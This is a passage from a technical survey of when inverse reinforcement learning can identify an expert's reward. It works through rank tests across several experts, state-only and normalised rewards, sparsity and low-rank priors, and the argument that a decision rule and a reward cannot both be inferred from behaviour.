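Together these give 0.4d = 0.8, so d = 2, and the observer recovers the reward that favours B. If the second expert had also chosen evenly, the logarithm would have been zero and the observer would have recovered the constant reward.

The solution is unique only if the two settings differ in the right way. Any two solutions of the equations differ by functions w and w̃ that satisfy

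w(s) − γE[w(s′) | s,a] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′) | s,a] for every s and a

Constant functions always satisfy this, because adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour. Cao and colleagues call the pair of settings *value-distinguishing* if, in every solution, at least one of w and w̃ is constant. They prove in their second theorem that, for such a pair, either no reward is compatible with both policies or the compatible reward is unique up to a constant.

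Any two different discount factors meet this condition in the two-state world. The same two subtractions give w(B) − w(A) = w̃(B) − w̃(A) and γ(w(B) − w(A)) = γ̃(w̃(B) − w̃(A)). If γ and γ̃ differ, both w(B) − w(A) and w̃(B) − w̃(A) must be zero.

Changing the transition law can also distinguish the reward functions. If "stay" and "move" swap effects but each action keeps its reward, only the expert with the constant reward is still equally likely to choose either action.

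For the quadratic rewards discussed earlier, Cao and colleagues show that two different discount factors are always enough to identify the reward. At γ = 0.9, the expert that dislikes distance and effort steers about two-thirds of the way back to zero instead of halfway, while the expert that only follows the rule "go halfway back" still goes halfway.

### How different the settings need to be

Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on the same random environment of 10 states and 5 actions that they had used for a single policy. They computed the expert's exact policies for γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.25, then searched for one reward and two value functions that reproduce both. The search now adjusted 70 numbers to match 100 probabilities.

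From six random starting points, the search with more than one policy recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as those from the search with one policy. It fit the policies less closely, however, with errors in the action probabilities on the order of 0.001 instead of 0.0001.

This experiment used exact policies and a large gap between the discount factors. Cao and colleagues warn that with estimated policies, the equations also need to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the policies don't become large errors in the values. They suggest checking the system's singular values, which measure how strongly it responds to changes in different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the constant, so the ratio to check is that of the largest to the second smallest.

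In the two-state world, this ratio is about 7.5 for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and about 250 for 0.5 and 0.51. At γ = 0.51, the expert that favours B chooses it with probability 0.505. After 10,000 observations in a state, the standard error is 0.005, as large as the difference between 0.505 and 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the expert chooses B with probability 0.69, and 100 observations are enough to distinguish this from 0.5.

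### A rank test for several experts

The value-distinguishing condition is awkward to check directly because it concerns all possible functions w and w̃. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent test. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the matrices of next-state probabilities for action a in the two settings, and let I be the identity matrix. For each action, form the block

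[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

and stack the blocks for all actions. The result has 2S columns, one for each unknown value. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, its number of linearly independent columns, is 2S − 1. The missing 1 is the constant. With n experts, the required rank is nS − 1.

Rolland and colleagues applied the test to 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all of them. The condition also held on a grid of 100 squares, both for two experts facing different amounts of random movement and for two experts with different discount factors.

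Random environments favour identification because their actions affect every state differently. If two experts differ only in their discount factors, the observer can identify the reward if and only if no function of the state, other than a constant, has the same expected next value under every action in every state. Rolland and colleagues give an environment with three states and two actions that doesn't meet this condition. From any given state, both actions lead to the third state with the same probability and differ only in how they divide the remaining probability between the first two. With two discount factors, the rank is 4, one short of the 5 required. Adding a third discount factor raises the rank to 8, the rank required for three experts, so the reward becomes identifiable.

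The test is also sensitive to error, since a tiny change in a matrix can change its rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin for estimated transition laws. If each estimated matrix is within ε of the true one (in the spectral norm, a measure of the size of a matrix), the reward is identifiable whenever the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix exceeds

ε × √(2A) × max(γ₁, γ₂)

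In the two-state world, this allows an error of up to 0.18 for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, but only 0.009 for 0.5 and 0.51. The number of samples needed grows as 1/ε², so the second pair needs roughly 400 times as many.

### What no number of experts can reveal

In some environments, parts of the reward stay hidden however many experts the observer watches. An *exogenous* variable is a part of the state, such as the weather, whose next value depends only on its current value and not on the action or the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that in any environment with such a variable, the observer cannot identify the reward from any number of experts, even if the variable behaves differently for each of them.

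An expert that receives an extra reward of 100 on every rainy day behaves like one that doesn't, because its actions don't affect the weather. Changing its discount factor or moving it to a wetter climate changes how much of this reward it collects, but not which action is best.

For the same reason, an observer who wants to predict behaviour doesn't need to know about that extra 100. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for when observed experts *generalise* to a new setting, meaning that every reward compatible with the experts' behaviour leads to an optimal policy there. The condition is that watching another expert in the new setting would not narrow the set of compatible rewards. This is a rank condition, so an observer who knows the new transition law and discount factor can check it before anyone acts in the new setting.

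Rolland and colleagues tried this on a grid where wind pushes the agent an extra step in a random direction. The wind is exogenous, so the reward was not identifiable. However, after four experts with different wind patterns, further experts added no information about the reward, and the recovered reward gave the optimal policy under a new wind pattern. They suspect that this number reflects the number of wind directions.

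A second experiment used a model from corporate finance in which a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. Two firms faced productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The rank was 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward, yet the two firms' policies were enough to predict investment when the standard deviation was 0.6. The test showed that an observer who also knew the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment could recover the weights exactly.

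Predicting behaviour at a new discount factor is not always possible, even in an unchanged environment. Rolland and colleagues show that observing experts with two discount factors is enough to predict behaviour at any other if one action's transition matrix commutes with each of the others. An action that always leaves the state unchanged has this property. In their three-state environment, no action has it, and two discount factors don't determine what an expert with a third would do.

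### Letting the observer choose the environments

Two policies tell us much less about the reward when the experts are perfectly optimal, because they give only inequalities that the reward must satisfy. But an observer who can design the environment can adjust it until the expert changes its choice, and use the point where that happens to measure the reward.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a simple procedure for state-only rewards. It splits the reward into an intrinsic part, which the expert brings to every task, and a task reward, which the observer sets. For a driver, the intrinsic part might include courtesy to pedestrians, and the task reward might be for parking successfully.

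The observer picks a reference state and sets its intrinsic reward to zero by convention. In every other state, the expert can either stay forever or go to the reference state and remain there. The expert stays if the intrinsic reward plus the task reward is positive and leaves if it is negative. Suppose that a state's intrinsic reward is 0.3 and the observer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1:

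| Task reward | What the expert does | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays | 0 to 1 |
| −0.5 | Leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| −0.25 | Stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| −0.375 | Leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 |

Each task halves the range of possible values for a state's intrinsic reward, and the observer can search all states at once by setting a different task reward in each. Seven tasks are enough to find every intrinsic reward to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states. In general, the number of tasks needed for an accuracy of ε grows with log(1/ε).

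The task rewards also fix the scale, so only the added constant remains unknown. If the expert gives up a task reward of 0.25 to avoid a state but not one of 0.5, the observer learns how much the expert dislikes that state, measured in units of task reward.

In the earlier paper *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer can change only the transition law. A logarithmic number of environments is still enough, but the scale is now undetermined as well. Suppose A is the expert's worst state and B its best, with rewards set to 0 and 1. The observer offers the expert a choice between staying in a third state, C, forever and a gamble that leads permanently to B with probability p and to A otherwise. The expert takes the gamble if p is greater than C's reward on this scale, so a search over p finds that reward. Multiplying all three original rewards by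 10 would multiply the value of both options by 10, so the expert would switch at the same p.

Rewards that differ only in scale and an added constant produce the same optimal policies in every environment, so the paper calls the ambiguity between them *representational*. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The paper calls the remaining ambiguity *experimental*, because observing the expert in a suitable further environment can remove it. No series of experiments can rule out a constant reward, so the procedure is guaranteed to recover the reward only if the expert has preferences.

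The observer may not be able to choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues consider a machine that proposes a policy for each new task, with a human who demonstrates the best policy only when the proposal falls short of it by more than ε. If the tasks are all alike, the machine may never identify the reward, but it can copy the first demonstration. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations is at most on the order of d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown reward parameters, even if an adversary chooses the tasks.

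Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the rewards still possible and plans with the reward at its centre. Each correction rules out the rewards on one side of the centre, and the algorithm encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid.

### When the experts do not share a reward

All these results assume that the reward stays the same across settings. When the transition law changes, this assumption is stronger than it appears. Cao and colleagues define the reward as a function of the state and action, which loses no generality in a fixed environment. But if the expert cares about the next state, changing where an action leads also changes that action's expected reward.

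Suppose the random walker's preference for B depends only on where each step starts and ends, not on the action taken. If the two actions swap effects, the walker still chooses evenly between them. An observer who assumes that each action has kept its reward will solve the equations and conclude that the reward is constant. More data would not reveal the mistake, because a constant reward fits both policies exactly.

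This happens because the reward that favours B is the constant reward with potential shaping, where Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −2, and the shaping terms cancel under every transition law. If rewards can depend on the next state, no collection of environments with the same discount factor can rule out such shaped versions, but changing the discount factor can. Amin and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the state.

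Using different discount factors usually means observing different people, who may want different things. Suppose the first expert, with γ = 0.5, has a constant reward, while the second, with γ = 0.9, gains 0.8 from every step that ends in B. The first chooses evenly and the second chooses B with probability 0.69. These are exactly the policies of two experts who share the reward that favours B, so the observer would infer a reward that neither of them has. Under that reward, an expert with γ = 0 would choose B with probability 0.27. With their own rewards and γ = 0, the first expert would choose B with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.69.

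The observer can sometimes detect such a mismatch, because the equations may have no solution. With S states and A actions, an identifiable pair of policies must pass S(A − 2) + 1 independent checks if the experts share a reward. An environment with 10 states and 5 actions gives 31 checks, so policies from two unrelated rewards would almost certainly fail. The two-state world gives only one check, and the two experts above pass it. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one expert as its environment changes over time, which removes the differences between people but still requires the expert's reward to stay the same.

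The binary search of Amin and colleagues cannot detect that an expert's preferences changed halfway through. Each answer halves the remaining range, so every sequence of answers fits some reward. The observer would have to repeat earlier tasks to notice the change.

The calculations with two discount factors also require the observer to know both. If the observer in the two-state example mistakenly assumed the second expert's discount factor was 0.7 instead of 0.9, the equations would make B worth 4 more than A instead of 2, and the resulting reward would fit both policies just as well.

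## More assumptions: state-only rewards, normalisation and sparsity

An observer who can watch only one expert in one environment has no second policy to compare, and can only narrow the set of candidate rewards by making assumptions about the reward itself. The observer can check some of these assumptions against the expert's behaviour. Others are easy to use but can't be tested, because they fit any behaviour.

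### Rewards that depend only on the state

Under a state-only reward, every action in a state earns the same immediate reward, so the expert can prefer one action to another only because of where it leads. For an entropy-regularised expert in an endless task, the softmax formula then requires

λ log π(a|s) − λ log π(b|s) = γE[v(s′) | s,a] − γE[v(s′) | s,b]

for any two actions a and b in the same state. Without the assumption, v could be any function of the state. Cao and colleagues prove that a compatible state-only reward exists exactly when some v satisfies all of these equations. The reward is then

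f(s) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′) | s,a] + v(s)

which comes out the same whichever action a the observer uses.

There are S × (A − 1) independent comparisons between actions and only S values to fit to them. If the comparisons determine v up to a constant, the remaining S(A − 2) + 1 can be used to test the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Two experts who share a reward leave the same number of tests. With many states and more than two actions, an expert whose reward depends on its actions will usually fail some of them.

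If the reward in the two-state world depends only on the state, where the expert goes can depend only on how much more B is worth than A. The expert must therefore choose B with the same probability from either state, which is the one condition the observer can check. The expert that gains 1 for remaining in B chooses B with probability 0.59 from A and 0.79 from B, so the observer can conclude that no state-only reward explains its behaviour.

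For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the v that best satisfies the equations in the least-squares sense, and accepting a reward that depends on the action as little as possible. In this example, that v makes the value of B 1.70 higher than that of A, when the true gap is 0.70. The resulting reward gives 1.5 for each step that begins in B and another 0.5 for staying in either state. It reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly but differs from the expert's reward.

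The random walker passes the check, because it chooses B with probability 0.5 from both states. The equations then make v constant, so the only compatible state-only rewards are constant. If the walker's true reward is the action-dependent one that favours B, the observer will conclude that the walker has no preferences. The behaviour satisfies the check exactly, so more data would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

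The check misses this reward because it is a constant reward with potential shaping. In general, behaviour can refute the state-only assumption only when no potential shaping turns the true reward into a state-only one. One common modelling choice gives the expert a reward ρ(s′) for the state it arrives in. Shaping with Φ = −ρ/γ turns this into ρ(s)/γ, which depends only on the current state. Its behaviour therefore passes every check, and the observer overestimates the expert's preferences by a factor of 1/γ. With γ = 1/2, an expert that gains 1 for each arrival in B looks like one that gains 2 for each step that begins in B.

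### When the state-only reward is unique

Even if a compatible state-only reward exists, there may be others. Two solutions for v can differ by any function whose expected next value is the same under every action in every state. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is unique up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only ones with this property. (They state the result for any discount factor from 0 up, but it needs γ above 0. An expert that ignores the future chooses evenly under every state-only reward.)

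Rolland and colleagues give the same condition for two experts who differ only in their discount factors. The state-only assumption therefore works in exactly those environments where watching a second expert with a different discount factor would work without the assumption.

With deterministic transitions, the condition depends only on which moves are possible. Two states are linked if the expert can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Cao and colleagues call an environment *reward-decomposable* if all its states are linked. When the expert chooses between two successor states, its choice probabilities determine the difference in their values. If all states are linked, these differences can be added along the chains to compare the values of any two states. In a deterministic environment, a state-only reward is therefore identifiable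 exactly when the environment is reward-decomposable.

In the three-state example from the discussion of tasks with a known end, the states are not all linked. The expert can go from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. B and C are linked because both can follow A. But the expert can reach A only from B, and it can go nowhere else from B, so A is not linked to either of the other states.

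Suppose γ = 1/2, and someone raises the reward in A by 100 and lowers the reward in B by 50. Every visit to B leads straight to A, so the two changes cancel (−50 + ½ × 100 = 0) and the expert's choices do not change. In a task with five decisions and a known end, this change would be visible, because the expert might make its last decision in B and never collect the 100.

A grid where the expert must move at every step also fails, because only squares of the same chessboard colour are linked. Letting the expert stand still on one square solves the problem here too.

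### The correction to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine had made a similar claim in 2018 for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method designed to find rewards that still work when the environment changes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains how it works. The method trains an imitator and a classifier together. The classifier tries to distinguish the expert's steps from the imitator's, using a score of the form

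g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is meant to capture the reward, and h the value of each state. If the imitator matches the expert perfectly and the classifier is flexible enough, this score equals log π(a|s) at every step the expert can take.

With deterministic transitions and a state-only reward, log π(a|s) also equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), for λ = 1. Write Δ for h − V, the error in the estimated values. Subtracting one expression from the other gives

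g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s′)

for every possible move from s to s′. The left-hand side does not depend on s′, so Δ must be equal at any two states that can follow s. If all states are linked, Δ is constant everywhere, and g differs from the true reward only by a constant.

Cao and colleagues object that Fu and co-authors did not state precisely how their condition depends on the choice of actions. On some readings the condition is too weak. If an environment has a single action that can lead to any state, all states are linked, but the expert never makes a choice, so its behaviour reveals nothing about its reward. The earlier example of an expert that cannot steer has the same problem, even though both possible rewards are state-only and all states are linked.

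When transitions are random, the correction adds the same condition on actions as for tasks with a known end: in every state, the expert needs as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as there are possible next states. Cao and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the reward is again identifiable exactly when the environment is reward-decomposable.

Random transitions cause another problem for the method. Kang points out that the score depends on which next state occurs, while log π(a|s) does not, so the two generally cannot be equal at every step. A 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues replaces h(s′) with an estimate of its expected value. This makes equality possible, but the observer still needs enough variety in the actions to identify the reward.

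### Fixing the reward of a reference action

Economists encountered the same ambiguity earlier, in models of dynamic discrete choice. These models describe people who repeatedly choose among a few options, such as a worker comparing job offers. At each step, the person sees a random bonus for each option and picks the one with the highest sum of bonus, reward and discounted future value. The analyst sees the choices but not the bonuses.

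If the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random values, the choices follow a softmax. Kang shows that with bonuses of unit scale and mean zero, this model is mathematically the same as an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1, so the same reward produces the same policy in both. A record of choices therefore cannot show whether a person randomises on purpose or responds to bonuses that nobody else sees.

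Results about one model therefore carry over to the other. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002, 19 years before the theorem of Cao and colleagues, that choice probabilities determine the reward only up to potential shaping. Economists usually address this by picking a reference action a* in each state and treating its reward as known, most often as zero. Kang cites the same 2002 paper and 1994 work by John Rust for this remedy. In Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines, for example, fixing a reward at zero lets the analyst estimate the cost of a replacement from the data.

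One known reward per state supplies exactly the S missing numbers. Setting r(s,a*) = 0 in the softmax formula gives

V(s) = −λ log π(a*|s) + γE[V(s′) | s,a*]

This is the value equation of someone who always takes the reference action and receives −λ log π(a*|s) at each step. It has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. If the expert rarely takes the reference action in a state, that state must offer something better, so its value is higher. Substituting V into the softmax formula then gives every other reward.

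The answer depends on which action the analyst chooses. For the expert that gains 1 from remaining in B, three common choices give these rewards:

| Step | Actual reward | "Move" earns 0 | "Stay" earns 0 | The two actions sum to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0 | −2 | −0.625 |

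All of them reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. Setting "move" to zero gives the right answer because the true reward for moving is zero in both states. Setting "stay" to zero is wrong only about the reward for staying in B, but that error makes the inferred rewards for both moves wrong too. In A, where the two actions truly earn the same, moving now appears to earn 1 more than staying. With no reward for staying in B, the formula can reproduce the expert's behaviour only by rewarding the move to B and penalising the move away.

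Kang describes the assumption as "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it leaves the model free to fit any preferences between actions. This is correct as far as fitting goes, since every policy that gives all actions a positive probability is compatible with exactly one reward that satisfies the assumption. For the same reason, nothing the expert does in an endless task could show the assumption to be false. That would take other evidence, such as directly measured rewards or the same expert's behaviour under another discount factor. But the assumption is still a claim about the expert, and the table shows how misleading the result can be when the claim is wrong.

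### Estimates and confidence intervals

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, extend the idea from a single action to an average over actions. The analyst chooses a reference policy ν and assumes that the average reward under ν in each state is a known number g(s). Putting all of ν's weight on one action gives the reference-action method. Making ν uniform and g zero gives the last column of the table. For λ = 1, the reward is

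r(s,a) = g(s) + q(s,a) − Σ_b ν(b|s)q(s,b)

where q is the Q-function of ν for the reward log π(a|s) − g(s). The extra generality is useful if a separate dataset records actual rewards for actions drawn from ν. The analyst can then estimate g from measurements instead of assuming it.

An earlier method, Deep PQR (Geng et al., 2020), also uses a reference action. According to van der Laan and colleagues, it solves the value equation for that action and then needs a separate regression to obtain the other rewards. The formula above avoids the regression.

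Their main contribution is valid confidence intervals for quantities computed from the reward, such as how well a given policy would do. Estimating the expert's policy with a flexible machine-learning model and inserting it into the formulas would give intervals centred in the wrong place, because the biases of such models shrink more slowly than the sampling noise.

van der Laan and colleagues therefore fit the models on one part of the data and use the rest to estimate and remove most of the bias. The correction compares the expert's actual choices and transitions with what the fitted models predict, giving more weight to the states and actions that matter most for the quantity of interest. Broadly, the bias that remains depends on products and squares of the models' errors. If each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of trajectories, the remaining bias becomes negligible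 next to the sampling noise, and ordinary confidence intervals are valid.

In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for the value of a fixed policy, and from 0.064 to 0.009 for the value of an expert that adapts to a changed set of actions. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 97.0% and 94.3% of runs. With 2,500 trajectories, coverage was 93.7% and 90.0%. Both values are calculated with log π(a|s) itself as the reward, so these simulations don't test the intervals for a normalised reward.

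An application to medical care does use one. The data cover 731 episodes of illness among employed people in a 1987 survey. On each day, a person decides whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. van der Laan and colleagues set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero on every day of illness, and estimated the reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor on the first day:

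| Assumed discount factor | Estimated reward | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.18 | −0.08 to 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.35 to 1.37 |

The estimate more than quadruples as the assumed discount factor rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and only the interval at 0.90 includes zero. Each interval accounts for the limited number of patients but not for possible errors in the discount factor or the normalisation. The normalisation is doubtful because working while ill is presumably worse on some days than on others, and a larger survey would not correct for that.

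### Rewards that change rarely

In a task with a known end, an unchanging reward is often identifiable, but if the reward may change at every step, one value function per step remains free. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, look for assumptions between these extremes. In their first problem, the observer assumes that the reward changes as seldom as possible. With T decisions and λ = 1, the task is to minimise the number of steps at which r_{t+1} differs from r_t, subject to

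r_t(s,a) = log π_t(a|s) − γE[v_{t+1}(s′) | s,a] + v_t(s), with v_T = 0

for every state, action and step. Minimising the number of non-zero changes is usually a hard computational problem, but here Shehab and colleagues give an algorithm that solves it exactly in polynomial time. It starts from the last decision and finds the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain. It then does the same for the decisions before that stretch, and continues back to the start. Each check only requires solving a system of linear equations.

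Working backwards one stretch at a time is safe because the reward chosen for a later stretch never limits how far back the next one can reach. The later stretch determines what each state is worth at the boundary. If those values change, shaping the reward throughout the earlier stretch compensates exactly, as it did for an unknown terminal reward. (The paper's proof adjusts only the last step of the earlier stretch, which would itself count as a change of reward. Shaping every step of the stretch fixes this.)

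The algorithm guarantees a reward that changes as few times as possible, which need not be the true reward. Suppose an expert in the two-state world, with γ = 1/2, makes 1,000 decisions. For the first 999 its reward is the same whatever it does, and at the last it gains 1 for finishing in A. It chooses evenly until the last decision and then goes to A with probability 0.73. The random walker with the hidden preference for B behaves identically, and its reward never changes. The algorithm therefore returns the reward that favours B, even though this expert preferred only to finish in A.

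Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid of 25 squares with five actions, 50 decisions and five changes of reward at random times. They scored the recovered change times with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 on average for random guesses:

| Data | Changes found, out of 5 | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 trajectories | 5.0 | 1.00 |
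| 1,000,000 trajectories | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 trajectories | 1.1 | 0.39 |

The method needs so much data because it accepts any reward that fits the estimated policy within its margin of error. If 200,000 trajectories are spread evenly over the squares, the margin for an action with probability 0.2 is about 0.14 in log π. At the mildest setting, the rewards changed by at most 0.1, so a single reward could often explain the behaviour on both sides of a change. With 8,000,000 trajectories, the margin falls to about 0.02.

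A specific limit on the number of reward changes can be tested, but the instruction to find the fewest changes cannot, because a reward that changes at every step fits any behaviour. On this grid, an arbitrary sequence of 50 policies would typically need a change at all 49 opportunities, so finding an explanation with only five changes is evidence that the reward was mostly stable.

### Rewards built from a few features

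The second assumption of Shehab and colleagues is that the reward can change at every step but is always a weighted sum of the same few features. The observer knows neither the features nor the weights. If the reward at each step is one column of a matrix, the number of features needed is the rank of that matrix. The observer therefore looks for the matrix of lowest rank that satisfies the same equations as before.

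This problem is hard to solve exactly, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard and much easier substitute. Their guarantee for rarely changing rewards does not extend to this method, which may not find the lowest rank.

Observed behaviour can show that an assumed limit on the number of features is wrong. On the same grid, each step's reward has 125 entries. The free value functions can change that reward in at most 50 independent directions, so the policy determines it in at least 75 others. An arbitrary sequence of 50 policies would typically produce 50 independent patterns in those remaining directions, and the reward would need 50 features to match them. An observer who assumed two features would find no reward that fits the policies.

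In the experiment, the true reward had two features, one for a home square and one for a square with water, and their weights drifted at random. The method recovered both features closely. But any two independent mixtures of the features would fit equally well, so Shehab and colleagues used the true features to choose among the mixtures before making the comparison. An observer without that knowledge would learn which rewards the features can produce together, but not that one feature stands for home and the other for water.

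They also used the recovered reward to plan in two altered grids, one with added barriers and one with sticky squares that are hard to leave. They compared it with dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, a 2022 method by Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, and with a maximum-entropy method that assumes an unchanging reward. The score is the log-likelihood that each resulting policy gives to the behaviour of an expert with the true reward, so values closer to zero are better:

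| Policy | Added barriers | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Planned with the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Planned with the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Expert's old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy, unchanging reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward came close to the true one in both grids. The two competing methods did worse than repeating the old policy in three of the four comparisons. But the test favours the low-rank method, because the true reward had exactly the structure that method is designed to find, while the maximum-entropy method could only fit a fixed reward even though the true one changed.

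## When the expert's decision rule is also unknown

Every result so far assumes that the expert's decision rule is known, but nobody knows the right one for people. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Orsini and colleagues that found that human demonstrations differ observably from those generated by the standard models. Inferring both the decision rule and the reward from behaviour fails without further assumptions. Using a standard model anyway is safe only if its errors are of certain kinds.

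### Many decision rules fit the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat the decision rule as a second unknown. They call it a planner, a function p that takes a reward and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. As before, the observer knows π exactly.

At least five pairs explain why an expert in the two-state world goes to B and stays there:

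| Decision rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: collects as much reward as possible | 1 for remaining in B, 0 otherwise |
| Anti-rational: collects as little as possible | −1 for remaining in B, 0 otherwise |
| Indifferent: follows this policy whatever the reward | 0 for every step |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for "move" in A and "stay" in B, 0 otherwise |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for "move" in A and "stay" in B, 0 otherwise |

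The indifferent rule would go to B under any other reward too. This proves Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, that for every policy and every reward, some decision rule maps that reward to that policy. The policy therefore leaves every entry of the reward free when the decision rule is unknown, compared with one free number per state when the expert is known to be entropy-regularised.

Watching the expert in more environments does not resolve the ambiguity. If "stay" and "move" swap effects, the rational expert and the anti-rational expert with the opposite reward both choose "stay" in A and "move" in B. The indifferent rule can also fit, because an observer can treat several environments as one large environment and let the rule return the expert's policy there.

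A Bayesian observer meets the same obstacle. The probability of the behaviour under a given reward is

P(π|R) = Σ_p P(π|R,p) P(p)

and it has no value until the observer supplies P(p), the prior probability of each decision rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly a machine could do if it acted on the expert's behalf without knowing the reward. They apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that every policy has, under some reward, at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward. In the two-state world, with rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 1/2 and a start in A, the largest possible regret is 4, the gap between returns of 2 and −2. Any deterministic policy could have this regret, because the true reward might be −1 for the actions it takes and 1 for the others. A machine that chose actions uniformly at random could still have a regret of 2.5.

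### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Scientists often face many explanations of the same data and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take any compatible pair. Applying its decision rule to its reward produces π, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to output π.
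2. A program for π needs only a short addition to output the indifferent pair ("return π whatever the reward", with a reward of zero) or the greedy pair ("reward 1 for whatever π does").
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

An indifferent rule can be simple even when the behaviour it reproduces is intricate, because the shortest program for that rule may contain a rational planner and the expert's actual reward, and run the planner on that reward to compute π. In the resulting pair, the whole program counts as the decision rule, and the official reward is zero.

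The anti-rational pair comes from negating both the decision rule and the reward of the rational pair. Doing this to any compatible pair gives another compatible pair of nearly the same complexity.

The argument so far shows only that simplicity cannot rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the right pair is considerably more complex than these, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A correct description of a buyer must specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is rational, and cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about it after hearing an argument for the other side. A particular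 division of behaviour into wants and mistakes would then contain information that the behaviour does not.

This part of the argument is qualitative, as they acknowledge. The main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false, because the correct pair of decision rule and reward function would then only tie with the degenerate pairs.

The formal part depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right pair has a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a "reasonable" language, in which the constructions above add at most c bits for some small c. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, since the constructions use little more than a loop over actions and a minus sign.

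A few bits can still matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit. With c = 10, the prior could favour a pair over its negation by about 1,000 to 1, and no behaviour would change those odds. But there is no reason to expect the prior to favour the right pair, since a program that minimises is about as short as one that maximises.

Other measures of simplicity also fail to rule out every degenerate pair. Counting running time as well as length does not penalise the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Requiring the rule and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the degenerate pairs in the table, but a pair that combines the indifferent pair in some states with the greedy pair in the rest can still meet this requirement.

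### What can separate the pairs

People often agree about what others want and when they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which rewards are likely. The standard expert models are normative assumptions, and so are the limits Kim and colleagues place on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. Those limits exclude most anti-rational explanations.

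Evans and colleagues made more specific assumptions, inferring preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. This works because the observer considers only a short list of biases, and it can fail if the expert has one that is not on the list.

Evidence about the expert's internal reasoning might also help identify the reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice plays poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. She calls his bet, which fits two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and think, based on his confident play, that he has the four tens.

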